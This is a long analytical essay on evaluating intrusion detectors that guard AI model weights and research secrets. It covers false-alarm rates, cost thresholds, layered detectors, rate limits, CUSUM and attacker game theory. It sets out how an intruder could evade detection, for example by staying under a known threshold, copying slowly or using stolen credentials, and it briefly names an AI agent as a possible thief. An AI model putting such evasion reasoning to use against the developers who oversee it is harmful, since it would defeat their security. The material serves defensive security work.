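The illustrative cluster logs ten million events a day. On one day an intruder causes 100 of them, so the base rate that day is 1 in 100,000, half of Axelsson's. The table shows five thresholds applied to the two hills described above.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
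| 2.00 | 98.7% | 2.3% | 99 | 227,500 | 0.04% |
| 3.09 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.72 | 77% | 0.01% | 77 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 4.26 | 60% | 0.001% | 60 | 100 | 38% |
| 5.00 | 35% | 0.00003% | 35 | 3 | 92% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise the 3.09 setting as catching 90% of malicious events with a false positive rate of one in a thousand. An analyst using it would open about 112 alerts for each real one. Raising the threshold to 4.26 removes about 9,900 false alerts but also loses 30 of the 90 true ones. More than one in three of the remaining alerts is real.

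These precision figures apply only to a day when an intruder is active. If that happens once a year, the 4.26 setting produces 60 true alerts and about 36,500 false ones a year, so roughly one alert in 600 is real. Almost all the true alerts arrive on one day, after months of only false alerts. Those months would teach a security officer to ignore alarms even when there was time to check them all, which is what Axelsson worried low precision would do.

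### Events and intrusions

A detection rate of 60% sounds poor, but the 60% refers to events, and a security team wants to catch intrusions. Suppose an intrusion leaves three malicious events and the detector misses each one independently with a probability of 40%. The whole intrusion escapes only if all three events do:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4%

Even at the threshold of 5, where the detector catches only 35% of events, an intrusion that leaves 100 events has a negligible chance of escaping detection, but a three-event intrusion would escape 27% of the time. A very high threshold, which reduces false alarms, is therefore suitable for a team that expects long, noisy intrusions, but not for one that worries about attackers who need only a few steps.

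The weak point is the assumption that detections are independent. If an intruder's method makes one event look ordinary, it probably makes the next one look ordinary as well. For the thief who copied a little each day, the fourteenth day was no more likely to trigger an alert than the first. In the extreme case, where the detector catches either all of an intruder's events or none, an intrusion of 100 events escapes 40% of the time. For a real detector, the chance of escape is somewhere between practically zero and 40%, a range too wide to be much use without tests on complete intrusions.

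False alarms accumulate in the same way. Assuming independence again, a harmless evaluation job that produces 1,000 events has about a 1% chance of raising at least one alert if the false positive rate per event is 0.001%, and a 63% chance if the rate is 0.1%.

Detectors' error rates are not directly comparable when they are counted in different units. Gu, Fogla and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability*, tested PHAD, a detector that looks for odd values in network packet headers. They reported a higher miss rate than PHAD's designers had, because they counted every packet in an attack and the designers counted whole attacks. Packets can be converted to connections by treating a connection as malicious if any packet in it is, but no such conversion exists between, for example, network packets and the commands that a program sends to its operating system. Strasburg,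 Basu and Wong (2016), in *A Cross-Domain Comparable Measurement Framework to Quantify Intrusion Detection Effectiveness*, rank the unit problem alongside the base-rate fallacy as a key obstacle to measuring detectors.

### Putting a price on mistakes

So far the choice of threshold has been subjective. Decision theory gives a rule for setting it, provided someone can quantify how bad each kind of mistake is.

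The rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a malicious event is to get a given score than a harmless one. In the picture of two hills, it is the height of the malicious curve at that score divided by the height of the harmless curve. Before anyone sees an event's score, the odds that it is malicious are p / (1 − p). Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds once the score is known.

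An alert on a harmless event wastes the cost of a false alarm. Silence on a malicious event incurs the cost of a miss. The team should raise an alert when the expected cost of silence is larger:

P(malicious) × cost of a miss > P(harmless) × cost of a false alarm

Dividing both sides by P(harmless) and by the cost of a miss leaves the odds on the left and the ratio of the two costs on the right. Replacing the odds with the likelihood ratio times p / (1 − p) then gives the rule:

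alert if likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × ((1 − p) / p)

Suppose investigating an alert costs $50 and losing the model costs $50 million, somewhat less than the reported cost of training GPT-4. The first factor is then one in a million and, with p at 0.00001, the second is about 100,000. Their product gives a cut-off of about 0.1, so the team should investigate an event even if its score is ten times as typical of harmless activity as of malicious activity.

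That odd conclusion follows from the inputs. At those prices, a $50 check is worthwhile for any event with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being an intrusion, and the average event on this day has a one-in-100,000 chance. On the illustrative cluster, a likelihood ratio of 0.1 corresponds to a threshold of about 1.57. At that threshold, the detector would catch 99.5% of malicious events and produce about 580,000 false alerts a day. If $50 pays for half an hour of an analyst's time, checking those alerts would take about 36,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts and cost $29 million a day.

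The calculation wrongly assigns the full $50 million loss to each missed event. The intruder produced 100 malicious events, so missing all of them would cost $5 billion by this method, even though the company has only one $50 million model to lose. Missing an event matters only if the detector also misses the rest of the intrusion. In a three-event intrusion with a 60% detection rate and independent misses, the detector has a 16% chance of missing both other events, so missing the third adds at most $8 million to the expected loss. With 100 events, one more miss adds almost nothing. The added loss is smaller still if an egress limit or another layer might stop the theft, or if the alert would come too late to help.

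A better calculation would use the cost and probability of a whole intrusion, not of a single malicious event, and would let the cost depend on how soon the team responds. Ulvila and Gaffney count an intrusion as detected only if the team catches it before it does any damage and responds immediately and effectively. They give all other intrusions a single average cost of failure, and suggest modelling delays explicitly as a refinement. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) partly does this by adding up labour, computing resources and attack damage in dollars, with time as one of the inputs.

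### How many alerts the team can read

In practice, staff time is likely to set the threshold long before the cost rule does. A team of ten analysts who each spend half an hour on an alert can investigate 160 a day. On the illustrative cluster that is exactly the total at the 4.26 setting, 60 true alerts and 100 false ones. Lowering the threshold further would only lengthen a queue that nobody reaches the end of. (What analysts actually get through in a day is a matter for field studies.)

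When the team can investigate only a fixed number of alerts, the best policy is to rank events by likelihood ratio and investigate from the top. This is more practical than the cost rule because the ranking doesn't depend on the base rate or the value of the model. The team can set the threshold from its own records of ordinary days by finding the score that 160 events exceed, or slightly fewer to leave room for real intrusions. The drawback is that harmless activity can fill the list. For example, a day of authorised security testing could push a real intrusion below the top 160, so that it wouldn't be investigated.

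The limit also shows what an extra analyst would be worth. At the 4.26 setting, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is about 7,600, compared with the 0.1 that the cost rule recommended. A cut-off of 7,600 would be right only if a missed event cost about $660, which nobody running a frontier laboratory believes. On the day of the intrusion, the first event below the threshold has about a 7% chance of being malicious, which easily justifies a $50 review. The team skips it because nobody is free to look, which is an argument for hiring another analyst.

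Cárdenas and colleagues describe the same adjustment from the operator's side. When there are more false alarms than the staff can handle, the operator can assign a larger penalty to each one, which moves the best setting down and to the left on the ROC curve. If there are still too many alerts, the operator raises the penalty again. Eventually the best setting reaches the corner where the detector flags nothing, which they interpret as a sign that the detector is not good enough for its environment. The remaining options are to hire more people or buy a better detector.

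Teams can also wait for more evidence before they respond to an alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every alert is expensive when few users are intruders, while ignoring alerts makes the detector pointless. Waiting suits intrusions that produce many events, but it doesn't help against a theft that produces only three events, and it gives the intruder more time to work.

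### Three ways to grade a detector

John Gaffney and Jacob Ulvila proposed in 2001 that buyers compare detectors by expected cost, and their 2003 paper restates and extends the method. They use a cost ratio C, the cost of failing to respond to an intrusion divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm. If the staff respond to every alert and to nothing else, the expected cost per event, in units of one false alarm, is:

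expected cost = (1 − p)F + C × p × (1 − D)

The best setting is the point on the ROC curve where the cost is lowest, and the better detector is the one with the lower minimum cost. The full version also compares this minimum with the cost of ignoring every alert and the cost of treating every event as an intrusion.

Ulvila and Gaffney tried the method on a detector resembling Columbia University's entry in a 1998 evaluation run for DARPA, the US defence research agency. That evaluation had 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 network sessions. With C at 500, the best setting had a detection rate of 72%, a false positive rate of 0.015% and an expected cost of about 0.009 per session. They also calculated that the detector was worth using only if the proportion of sessions that were intrusions was between about one in 15 million and one in 140. Below that range, ignoring every alert had the lowest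 expected cost, and above it, treating every session as an intrusion did.

With one bad day a year, the illustrative cluster's base rate averages one event in 36.5 million. If we treat an event as equivalent to a session, that rate is below the lower limit when C is 500, so the team should switch this detector off. When C is a million, the ratio from the $50 million example, the team should keep it running. The method is sound, but reasonable people could make different guesses about the inputs and reach opposite decisions.

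Gu and colleagues make this their main objection. The cost ratio is subjective and hard to estimate, and when it is very large or very small the expected cost no longer depends on the detector's error rates, because the cheapest policy is to respond to everything or to nothing. They propose a measure without explicit costs, called intrusion detection capability, or C_ID:

C_ID = I(X; Y) / H(X)

X records whether an event is malicious, and Y records whether the detector raised an alert. The entropy H(X) measures an observer's uncertainty about X before seeing the alerts, and the mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the alerts remove. Dividing I(X; Y) by H(X) gives a score from 0 for an uninformative detector to 1 for a perfect one.

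C_ID reflects Axelsson's point about false alarms. In one of the paper's examples, the base rate is 1 in 100,000, and a detector with false positive and miss rates of 10% each has a C_ID of 0.14. Cutting the miss rate to 1% raises C_ID to 0.18, while cutting the false positive rate to 1% raises it to 0.31.

However, C_ID does not account for how many alerts a team can read. In the illustrative cluster, it is nearly the same at a threshold of 3.09 (0.47), which produces 10,000 false alerts a day, as at 4.26 (0.49), which produces 100. Of the five thresholds, 3.72 has the highest C_ID, 0.52, and produces 1,000 false alerts a day.

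The paper's comparison of two real detectors has the same weakness. Gu and colleagues gave a score of 0.033 to PAYL, which looks for unusual byte patterns in network traffic, and 0.008 to Snort, a rule-based system. PAYL caught 10.6% of attack packets and Snort caught 1.2%, partly because the attacks came from a tool designed to evade Snort. But the published rates imply that about one PAYL alert in 650 was real, compared with one Snort alert in seven. A small team might well choose Snort despite its very low detection rate.

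Using C_ID also means making assumptions about cost. Cárdenas and colleagues show that maximising it is equivalent to minimising an expected cost with particular costs already assigned to misses and false alarms. On the ROC curve from the 1998 evaluation, a miss is treated as about 59 times as costly as a false alarm, and anyone who uses C_ID there implicitly accepts that ratio.

Cárdenas and colleagues prefer to show the choice instead of reducing it to one number. Their intrusion detector operating characteristic, or IDOC, plots the detection rate against precision and draws a separate curve for each plausible base rate. They argue that people find it hard to judge whether a false positive rate of 0.1% is much better than 0.5%, while the share of alerts that are real has an obvious meaning. For two settings on the illustrative cluster, the method gives these values for precision:

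| Base rate | Precision at 3.09 (detects 90%) | Precision at 4.26 (detects 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 38% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.09% | 6% |
| 1 in 36.5 million (one bad day a year) | 0.002% | 0.16% |

This is probably the most useful of the three for a security team, because a manager who doesn't know the base rate can see how much the answer changes across a plausible range. The final choice is still a matter of judgement, and the manager also needs the expected number of alerts, because precision alone isn't enough to work out how many analysts to hire.

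Each method needs information that a defender rarely has. Expected cost requires the base rate and the cost of a miss, and there is no agreed price for a stolen model. C_ID doesn't require the cost of a miss, but it still requires the base rate. Gu and colleagues could calculate the base rate because their test data had every attack labelled, which live logs do not. The IDOC curve needs only a range of base rates, but a range based on past incidents leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed.

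All three also take the detection rate as an input. A defender can estimate the false positive rate from a few weeks of ordinary logs, because nearly every event in them is harmless. But estimating the detection rate requires attacks that have already been identified or staged, so the estimate may not hold for an intruder who does something different.

Researchers have not settled on any of these measures. *Are Intrusion Detection Studies Evaluated Consistently* identified 22 metrics in common use and reviewed a sample of 495 papers, 159 of which were relevant. The relevant studies used many different metrics and rarely considered the trade-offs between them, so buyers often can't compare published detectors.

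## The mathematics of several layers, detection delay and an adapting attacker

A security team usually runs several detectors. One might score logins, another network traffic and a third file access, and the team decides how many must raise an alert before an analyst investigates. Calculations for a single threshold don't include this choice or the detection delay, although an alert is of little use after the weights have been stolen. They also assume that the intruder never reacts to the defence.

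### Three detectors, three rules

Suppose each of the three detectors catches 70% of intrusions and flags 0.1% of harmless events. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so an error by one makes an error by another no more likely. If the team investigates an alert from any one of them, an intrusion escapes only when all three miss it:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%

The team therefore catches 97.3% of intrusions. But each harmless event also has three chances to set off an alarm, so the false positive rate roughly triples to 0.3%. If the team waits until all three detectors agree, it catches 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, of intrusions, and the false positive rate falls to one in a billion. If it waits for any two of the three, it catches 78.4% of intrusions, with a false positive rate of about 0.0003%.

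On the illustrative cluster with ten million events a day, one detector alone raises about 10,000 false alerts daily. The two-of-three rule raises about 30 and still catches more intrusions. Moving a single detector's threshold could never both reduce false alerts and catch more intrusions, so the rule appears to be the better option.

Requiring detectors to agree helps less if they raise false alarms on the same events. An authorised security test, or a researcher starting an unfamiliar kind of job, can look odd in the login, network and file records at once. If such events cause one in ten of each detector's false alarms, the two-of-three rule produces about 1,000 false alerts a day instead of 30. Requiring all three to agree hardly reduces that number, because these events trigger all three.

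The team also has to define when two detectors agree, because detectors that read different logs rarely judge the same record. It might pair a login alert with a file alert if both concern the same account within a certain period. A longer period produces more coincidental pairs. Suppose the cluster has 1,000 equally busy accounts and each detector scores ten million records a day. Pairing alerts from the same account within the same minute gives about 200 false pairs a day, and pairing them within the same hour gives about 6,500. A short period reduces false alerts, but it misses an intruder who logs in on Monday and copies files on Thursday.

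### When the detectors miss the same intrusion

Independent misses are even less plausible than independent false alarms. Suppose one intrusion in five uses valid stolen credentials, looks like permitted work throughout and evades all three detectors. No combination of the three can then catch more than 80% of intrusions, and adding detectors with the same blind spot would not raise that limit.

The table is based on the assumption that each detector independently catches 87.5% of the remaining intrusions, which keeps its average detection rate at 70%. The false alerts are the same as in the independent case.

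| Investigate when | Intrusions caught, independent misses | Intrusions caught, one in five blinds all | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, used alone, alerts | 70% | 70% | 10,000 |
| Any of the three alerts | 97.3% | 79.8% | 30,000 |
| Two of the three alert | 78.4% | 76.6% | 30 |
| All three alert | 34.3% | 53.6% | 0.01 |

The shared blind spot weakens the any-of-three rule most, although that rule had looked safest. The share of intrusions that escape it rises from 2.7% to 20.2%. Its lead over the two-of-three rule shrinks from 19 percentage points to three, and it still produces a thousand times as many false alerts. A team that chose it for its 97.3% detection rate would detect only 79.8% of intrusions.

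Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give a formula for this problem, which they took from research on software reliability. Engineers there had hoped that separate teams writing separate versions of a program would make different mistakes. In experiments the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, although a system built from several versions was still much more reliable on average than a single version. For two detectors, A and B, the formula is:

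P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Q_A and Q_B are the detectors' average miss rates. θ_A is the chance that A misses a particular attack, so it varies between attacks, and θ_B is the same for B. The covariance is positive when A and B tend to miss the same attacks. In the example with the blind spot, each detector misses 30% on average, so the product is 9%. The covariance adds 12.25%, for a total of 21.25%. The covariance is larger than the product here, and Littlewood and Strigini report that in some software experiments it was much larger.

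The formula assumes that the two detectors fail independently on any one fully specified attack. That is plausible if they run on separate machines, but less plausible if one overloaded log server feeds both. The formula also shows that a pair can do better than independent detectors would if the covariance is negative, which means each detector tends to catch what the other misses. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for deliberately making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others.

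Because of this, the two best detectors may not make the best pair. In this invented example, three detectors face intrusions, half of which use stolen credentials and half of which use malicious software packages.

| Detector | Misses with stolen credentials | Misses with malicious packages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 70% | 40% |

If misses are independent within each type of attack, A and B together miss 13% of intrusions, while A and C together miss 6%, even though C is the weakest of the three on its own. If every intruder switched to stolen credentials, A and B would miss 25% of intrusions, whereas A and C would miss at most 7% whichever method intruders chose.

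A team needs each detector's miss rate for each type of attack to do this calculation. Littlewood and Strigini complained that the few published tests often gave only an average. They also pointed out that attackers control the mixture of attacks, so an average from last year's intrusions may be wrong this year. The one-in-five figure above also assumes a particular mixture. Intruders who learned that stolen credentials get past all three detectors would use them every time if they could.

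### How long protection has to last

Time-based security compares the intruder's clock with the defender's. A defence works if:

protection time > detection delay + response time

Protection time runs from the intruder's first action to the loss of the asset. Response time runs from when the defender recognises the intrusion to when the intruder loses access. Under this rule, a lock doesn't have to hold for ever, but one that holds for a week won't protect the asset if nobody checks for intruders for a month.

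Much of the protection time for model weights can come from the size of the file, which is why Anthropic limits the speed of outgoing data. The table shows how long it would take to send each of three files out of an environment at two speeds.

| File | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| Weights of a 70-billion-parameter model | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 1.3 days |
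| An archive of code | 16 MB | 0.13 seconds | 13 seconds |

At the faster speed, an intruder could copy the large model overnight, before the morning shift arrives. At the slower speed, a team that needs a day to respond has about 17 days to notice the copying. Defenders also have the time the intruder spends looking for the weights, provided the search leaves traces that a detector can pick up.

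Rearranging the rule gives the highest limit that a developer can afford:

rate limit < file size / (detection delay + response time)

With a detection delay of 30 days and a response time of two days, the limit for the 2 TB model is about 5.8 Mbit/s. The limit has to cover the whole environment, because if each machine had its own limit of 10 Mbit/s, a thief using 100 machines would again need only 4.4 hours. The calculation also assumes that nobody carries the weights out on a disk and that the thief cannot shrink the file. If a copy compressed to a quarter of the size were good enough, the theft would take less than five days at 10 Mbit/s instead of 18.5.

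A slow connection does not stop an intruder who is never detected. At 10 Mbit/s, an intruder can send out about 39 TB in a year, or nearly 20 copies of the large model. If well-resourced attackers persist for years, as RAND believes, a rate limit helps only when the developer detects the transfer itself. The developer therefore needs to keep legitimate outgoing traffic small and predictable enough that a steady extra flow stands out.

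### Secrets too small for a rate limit

At 10 Mbit/s, an attacker can copy out the 16 MB code archive in 13 seconds, and a password or access key in less than a thousandth of a second. Lowering the limit a hundredfold would give the defender about 21 minutes to detect and stop the code transfer, but would probably make the environment unusable for research. Research know-how might not pass through the network at all.

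*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines this last kind of secret. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a way to train a model better or run it more cheaply. The insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some fit into a few sentences, so they lack what the report calls a natural "size defense". Participants in RAND's workshop said that even a transformative insight could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

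Even a small secret can be valuable. For language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give the thief one model that is ready to use, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has enough computing power, data and skilled engineers to use it. Some insights lose their advantage within weeks, because other researchers find them independently or something better comes along. Those need protection only until they are no longer worth stealing, which is much easier than protecting them indefinitely.

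Since the transfer takes almost no time, the protection time has to come from making the secret slow to reach. RAND's main answer is compartmentalisation, which means that fewer machines hold a given insight and fewer people know all of it. A thief then has to get into several compartments or recruit several people, and each attempt is another chance for somebody to notice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection. The lowest two are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of data, programmes against insider threats and divided networks. The top two may require isolated, shielded facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and some of their measures might need government help.

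Monitoring can do less to protect insights than to protect weights, because people can leak insights in conversations that probably wouldn't appear in any log. The report lists 44 ways of obtaining insights. The 20 specialists it consulted around a workshop in May 2025 judged recruitment of staff and other human routes to be highly feasible even for the least capable attackers, but nobody has measured how often such leaks happen.

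### Adding up small changes

A rate limit forces a thief to copy data slowly, and a daily threshold misses slow copying. The patient thief in the earlier example took an extra 10 GB a day for 14 days through a researcher's account that normally averaged 40 GB a day, with a standard deviation of 15 GB.

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of small excesses instead of judging each day separately. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, give the rule as:

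S(k) = max(0, S(k − 1) + z(k))

S(k) is the total after day k, and the detector raises an alert when S(k) exceeds a threshold. The daily contribution z(k) must be negative on average when there is no theft. For this account, z(k) can be the day's volume minus 45 GB, the normal average plus an allowance of 5 GB. The total then tends to fall by 5 GB on ordinary days, and the floor at zero prevents a quiet month from building up a negative total that would hide a later theft. During a theft, the total tends to rise by 5 GB a day.

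The threshold now trades false alarms against delay. If the daily volumes are independent and follow a bell curve, a standard approximation gives these averages for one account, with the theft starting when the total is at zero:

| Threshold on the total | Time between false alarms | Delay in catching the thief |
|---|---|---|
| 30 GB | 23 days | 5.5 days |
| 60 GB | 121 days | 11 days |
| 90 GB | 509 days | 17 days |

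With the threshold at 90 GB, the alarm comes an average of three days after the theft has finished. At 60 GB, the team can usually interrupt the theft. A detector that tested each day separately, with a threshold giving one false alarm in 121 days, would take an average of 24 days to detect the same theft. Even so, a team watching 1,000 such accounts at the 60 GB setting would get about eight false alarms a day from this measurement alone.

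CUSUM is also sensitive to a wrong baseline. If the researcher starts a project that raises her average from 40 to 45 GB, false alarms at the 60 GB setting occur about every 27 days instead of every 121. The method detects a lasting change but does not distinguish theft from a new project. New projects are common on a research cluster, so the team would have to update the baseline often, but not so readily that slow theft becomes part of it.

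A thief who knows the allowance can stay below it. At 3 GB a day the total no longer tends to rise, but copying 140 GB takes 47 days, which gives every other layer more time. Ghafouri, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *A game-theoretic approach for selecting optimal time-dependent thresholds for anomaly detection*, also found that smaller attacks took longer to detect when they simulated CUSUM on water-quality measurements. They tested six sizes of attack, with 1,000 simulations at each threshold.

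### Attackers who know the threshold

An intruder who knows a fixed alert threshold can work out how much data to take without triggering it. Suppose a researcher's account normally uses 40 GB a day and triggers an alert above 100 GB. Ignoring daily variation in the researcher's own use, the intruder can take 59 GB a day and have all 140 GB of the model's weights in three days.

The team could instead draw each day's limit at random from 60, 80 and 100 GB and keep it secret. The thief who takes 59 GB a day now has a 96% chance of setting off at least one alarm in three days, and taking 39 GB a day for four days still gives an 80% chance. To be safe, the thief has to stay below 20 GB a day, which means spending at least eight days. The random limit flags about 3% of harmless days, compared with 9% for a permanent limit of 60 GB. It provides most of the benefit of the strict limit with about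 a third of the false alarms, though that is still far more than the fixed 100 GB limit would produce.

*Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) cites research by Lisý and others that reached a similar conclusion, that randomising the threshold may force a strategic attacker into less efficient attacks. This assumes that the attacker can learn the range of possible thresholds but not the one drawn that day, though an insider on the security team might know both.

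Game theory treats the choice of threshold as a contest in which the defender moves first and the attacker, having worked out the defender's settings, picks the most damaging reply. The defender therefore chooses the threshold that leaves the attacker's best reply least harmful. The 2016 model by Ghafouri and colleagues adds up two losses:

defender's loss = cost of investigating false alarms + damage between the start of the attack and its detection

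They applied it to a water network over 24 hours, where sabotage does more harm when demand is high. The best fixed threshold gave a loss of 181.86 in the model's units. Letting the threshold change during the day, with a penalty for each change, cut the loss to 138.88. The detector became much more sensitive around midday and was nearly inactive during the night and morning. Damage from the best attack fell from 99 to 39, while the combined losses from false alarms and threshold changes rose from about 83 to 100. Once the penalty reached 45 units per change, the best policy was to keep the threshold fixed. In the 2019 version, which allows several types of attack, the loss fell from 222.45 to 187.72.

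A developer could apply the same idea to a training run by making the detectors around checkpoints stricter as the run nears its end, because the last checkpoints are worth more to a thief than the first. The water model doesn't fit weight theft exactly, however. It assumes that damage accumulates hour by hour until someone stops the attack, whereas most of the damage from stolen weights occurs when the copy is complete, and stopping the thief afterwards recovers nothing. It also assumes that the attacker never quits before detection and that the defender knows how much damage each hour would bring.

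Thresholds can vary between machines as well as over time. Laszka and colleagues gave each computer its own detector and let the attacker choose which group of computers to attack. At the best settings, every computer is in at least one of the groups tied as the attacker's best target. If one were not, the defender could relax its detector and reduce false alarms without giving the attacker a better target. Using one threshold everywhere led to losses at least 8% higher than their method in an example with three computers, and at least 18% higher in a water network with 18 sensors. Tuning each detector without considering the others also did worse.

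For a research cluster, this supports stricter detection around weight storage than around ordinary evaluation machines. The size of the saving is less certain, because Laszka and colleagues calculate the chance of escaping several detectors by multiplying their miss rates. This assumes that the detectors fail independently, an assumption Littlewood and Strigini warn against. If the detectors share a blind spot, attacking more computers increases the intruder's risk of being detected by less than the model predicts.

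These models take the attack for granted, but some people might be put off trying. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005), in *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, concluded that a detection system benefits a company through deterrence, and only if its detection rate exceeds a critical value that depends on what hackers stand to gain and lose. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu (2007), in *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies*, give this condition explicitly in a related model:

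detection rate ≥ hacker's benefit / penalty if caught

If a successful hack is worth 60 to the hacker and the penalty is 100, the critical detection rate is 60%. With a detector that catches 80% of hacks, the company needs to investigate only three-quarters of its alerts to deter hacking. With one that catches 50%, hacking is still worthwhile even if the company investigates every alert, so it must also check some users who raised none. Those users look less suspicious than they would without a detector, so in the model's equilibrium the company checks them only if hacking is more common than it would be without one, which leaves the company worse off than if it had no detector.

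Badly chosen settings can also make two layers worse than one. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu found cases where a firewall and a detection system each benefited a company alone, but using both benefited it less than using just one. Setting both optimally removed this problem. The firewall should then let more traffic through than it would without a detector behind it, while the detector's best setting stays the same. A developer that adds a layer without adjusting the others may therefore benefit less than expected.

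These results assume that hackers weigh gains against penalties and know roughly how the company has configured its defences, and that the company's investigations always find the truth. The 2007 model also assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the benefit. That could be true for an employee who risks losing a career and going to prison. It fits poorly for a state agency whose staff will never stand trial in the developer's country, and it is unclear what would count as a penalty for an AI agent. The prospect of being caught may not deter either of these attackers, so detection has to interrupt the theft.

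## Tests of detectors on data with known attacks

To measure the detection rate that these calculations depend on, researchers record computer activity, add attacks whose times and targets they know, run a detector on the data and count how many attacks it finds. Some detectors have scored very high on such tests over the past 25 years. But the best-known datasets come from simulated networks, not from clusters that train AI models, and the simulation often makes attacks easier to detect than in practice.

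### The DARPA evaluations of 1998 and 1999

The method took its present form at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which ran two large evaluations for DARPA. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes the first. The researchers considered recording a real network under attack, but this would have exposed private information and could have damaged working systems. Removing the private information would have meant examining every email, file transfer and web session. They therefore built an isolated network that imitated the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet. Programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers, and a few real machines appeared as thousands.

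The laboratory launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types, mostly against three Unix computers. Some attacks scanned for weaknesses or overloaded a service. In others, an outsider without an account broke in, or an ordinary user gained administrator rights. Six research groups tuned their detectors on seven weeks of data with the attacks marked. They then ran the detectors on two weeks of unmarked data and sent back lists of the attacks they had found.

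At ten false alarms a day, the best systems caught between 63% and 93% of attacks of types they had seen in training. They did much worse on types that appeared only in the test weeks, missing roughly half of the new break-ins from outside and new denial-of-service attacks. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, gives a harsher summary of the same results, putting detection of new attacks in those two categories below 25%, even at high false alarm rates.

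At the best setting that Ulvila and Gaffney found for their model of a 1998 entry, the detector would have caught about 31 of the 43 intrusion attempts and raised 99 false alarms, so about one alert in four would have been real. That is roughly ten false alarms a day if the two test weeks contained ten days of traffic. The test network was small, however, and the same false positive rate of 0.015% would produce 1,500 false alerts a day on the illustrative cluster.

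For the 1999 evaluation, the laboratory added a Windows NT machine, attacks from inside the base and stealthier versions of old attacks. Eight groups took part, and the data contained more than 200 attacks of 58 types. The training data included two weeks without attacks so that anomaly detectors could learn what was normal. An alert counted as a detection if it identified the right computer and came during the attack, usually with a minute's leeway on either side. The laboratory scored each detector only on the attacks its designers said it could detect, so the scores are higher than they would be if all attacks were counted.

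With at most ten false alarms a day, the best system in each category caught an average of 72% of old attacks carried out openly, but only 19% of new ones. Every system missed every instance of ten attack types. The table shows the highest detection rate any system achieved on three of the target computers, with the number of attacks in brackets.

| Attack | Solaris | Linux | Windows NT |
|---|---|---|---|
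| Scan for weaknesses | 60% (5) | 60% (8) | 80% (5) |
| Denial of service | 63% (19) | 84% (19) | 69% (16) |
| Break-in from outside | 50% (12) | 64% (25) | 40% or less (12) |
| User gains administrator rights | 100% (11) | 40% or less (10) | 40% or less (13) |
| Theft of protected files | 100% (6) | 40% or less (4) | 40% or less (5) |

Both perfect scores were on the Solaris machine, which kept a detailed audit log of what programs did. The Linux machine had no comparable log. Windows NT had one, but the research groups had little experience with it. A later analysis found that rules written for the particular attacks could have detected all but two of the Windows NT attack types, with far fewer than ten false alarms a day. An anomaly detector that used a neural network to learn the normal sequence of programs' requests to the operating system also caught all 11 attempts to gain administrator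 rights on Solaris, matching the best rule-based systems. These results relied on detailed logs, which is discouraging for research clusters because NIST's draft ranks the computing machines last for logging detail.

Detectors that read network traffic also tended to miss slow scans, because their rules raised an alert only when a scan exceeded a fixed speed. Attackers could often learn just as much from a slow scan. Someone who steals data by copying a little each day exploits the same weakness.

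### Why ten false alarms a day was too optimistic

The low false alarm rates were the least reliable part of the results. Lippmann and colleagues themselves thought the rates were probably low because the traffic was light and changed little over time, and because there were three weeks of data for tuning. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (November 2000), a long critique mainly of the first evaluation, McHugh objected that nobody had shown that simulated traffic would set off the same false alarms as real traffic.

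Real internet traffic contains a lot of harmless junk. Faulty software sends malformed packets, sometimes so many at once that they look just like a deliberate attempt to flood a network. McHugh found no sign in the published record that the simulation included such traffic. A detector tested on data without it has little chance to raise the false alarms it would raise in use.

The simulated base also carried little traffic, averaging between 9 and 51 kilobits a second on the four days that McHugh checked. A university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. McHugh estimated that the detectors might raise 10 to 100 times as many false alarms on a network carrying megabits a second. Ten false alarms a day would then become 100 to 1,000, and Lippmann and colleagues considered a detector almost unusable once it produced hundreds.

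McHugh also objected to measuring false alarms per day, because someone could produce any daily rate by changing the times recorded in the data, without changing the detector or the traffic. He wanted to divide false alarms by the number of decisions the detector made about harmless activity, in whatever unit that detector used. The daily measure came from speech recognition, where a military customer knew that an operator could handle only a limited number of alarms. It still helps in planning how many analysts to hire, provided the evaluators publish the traffic volume with it.

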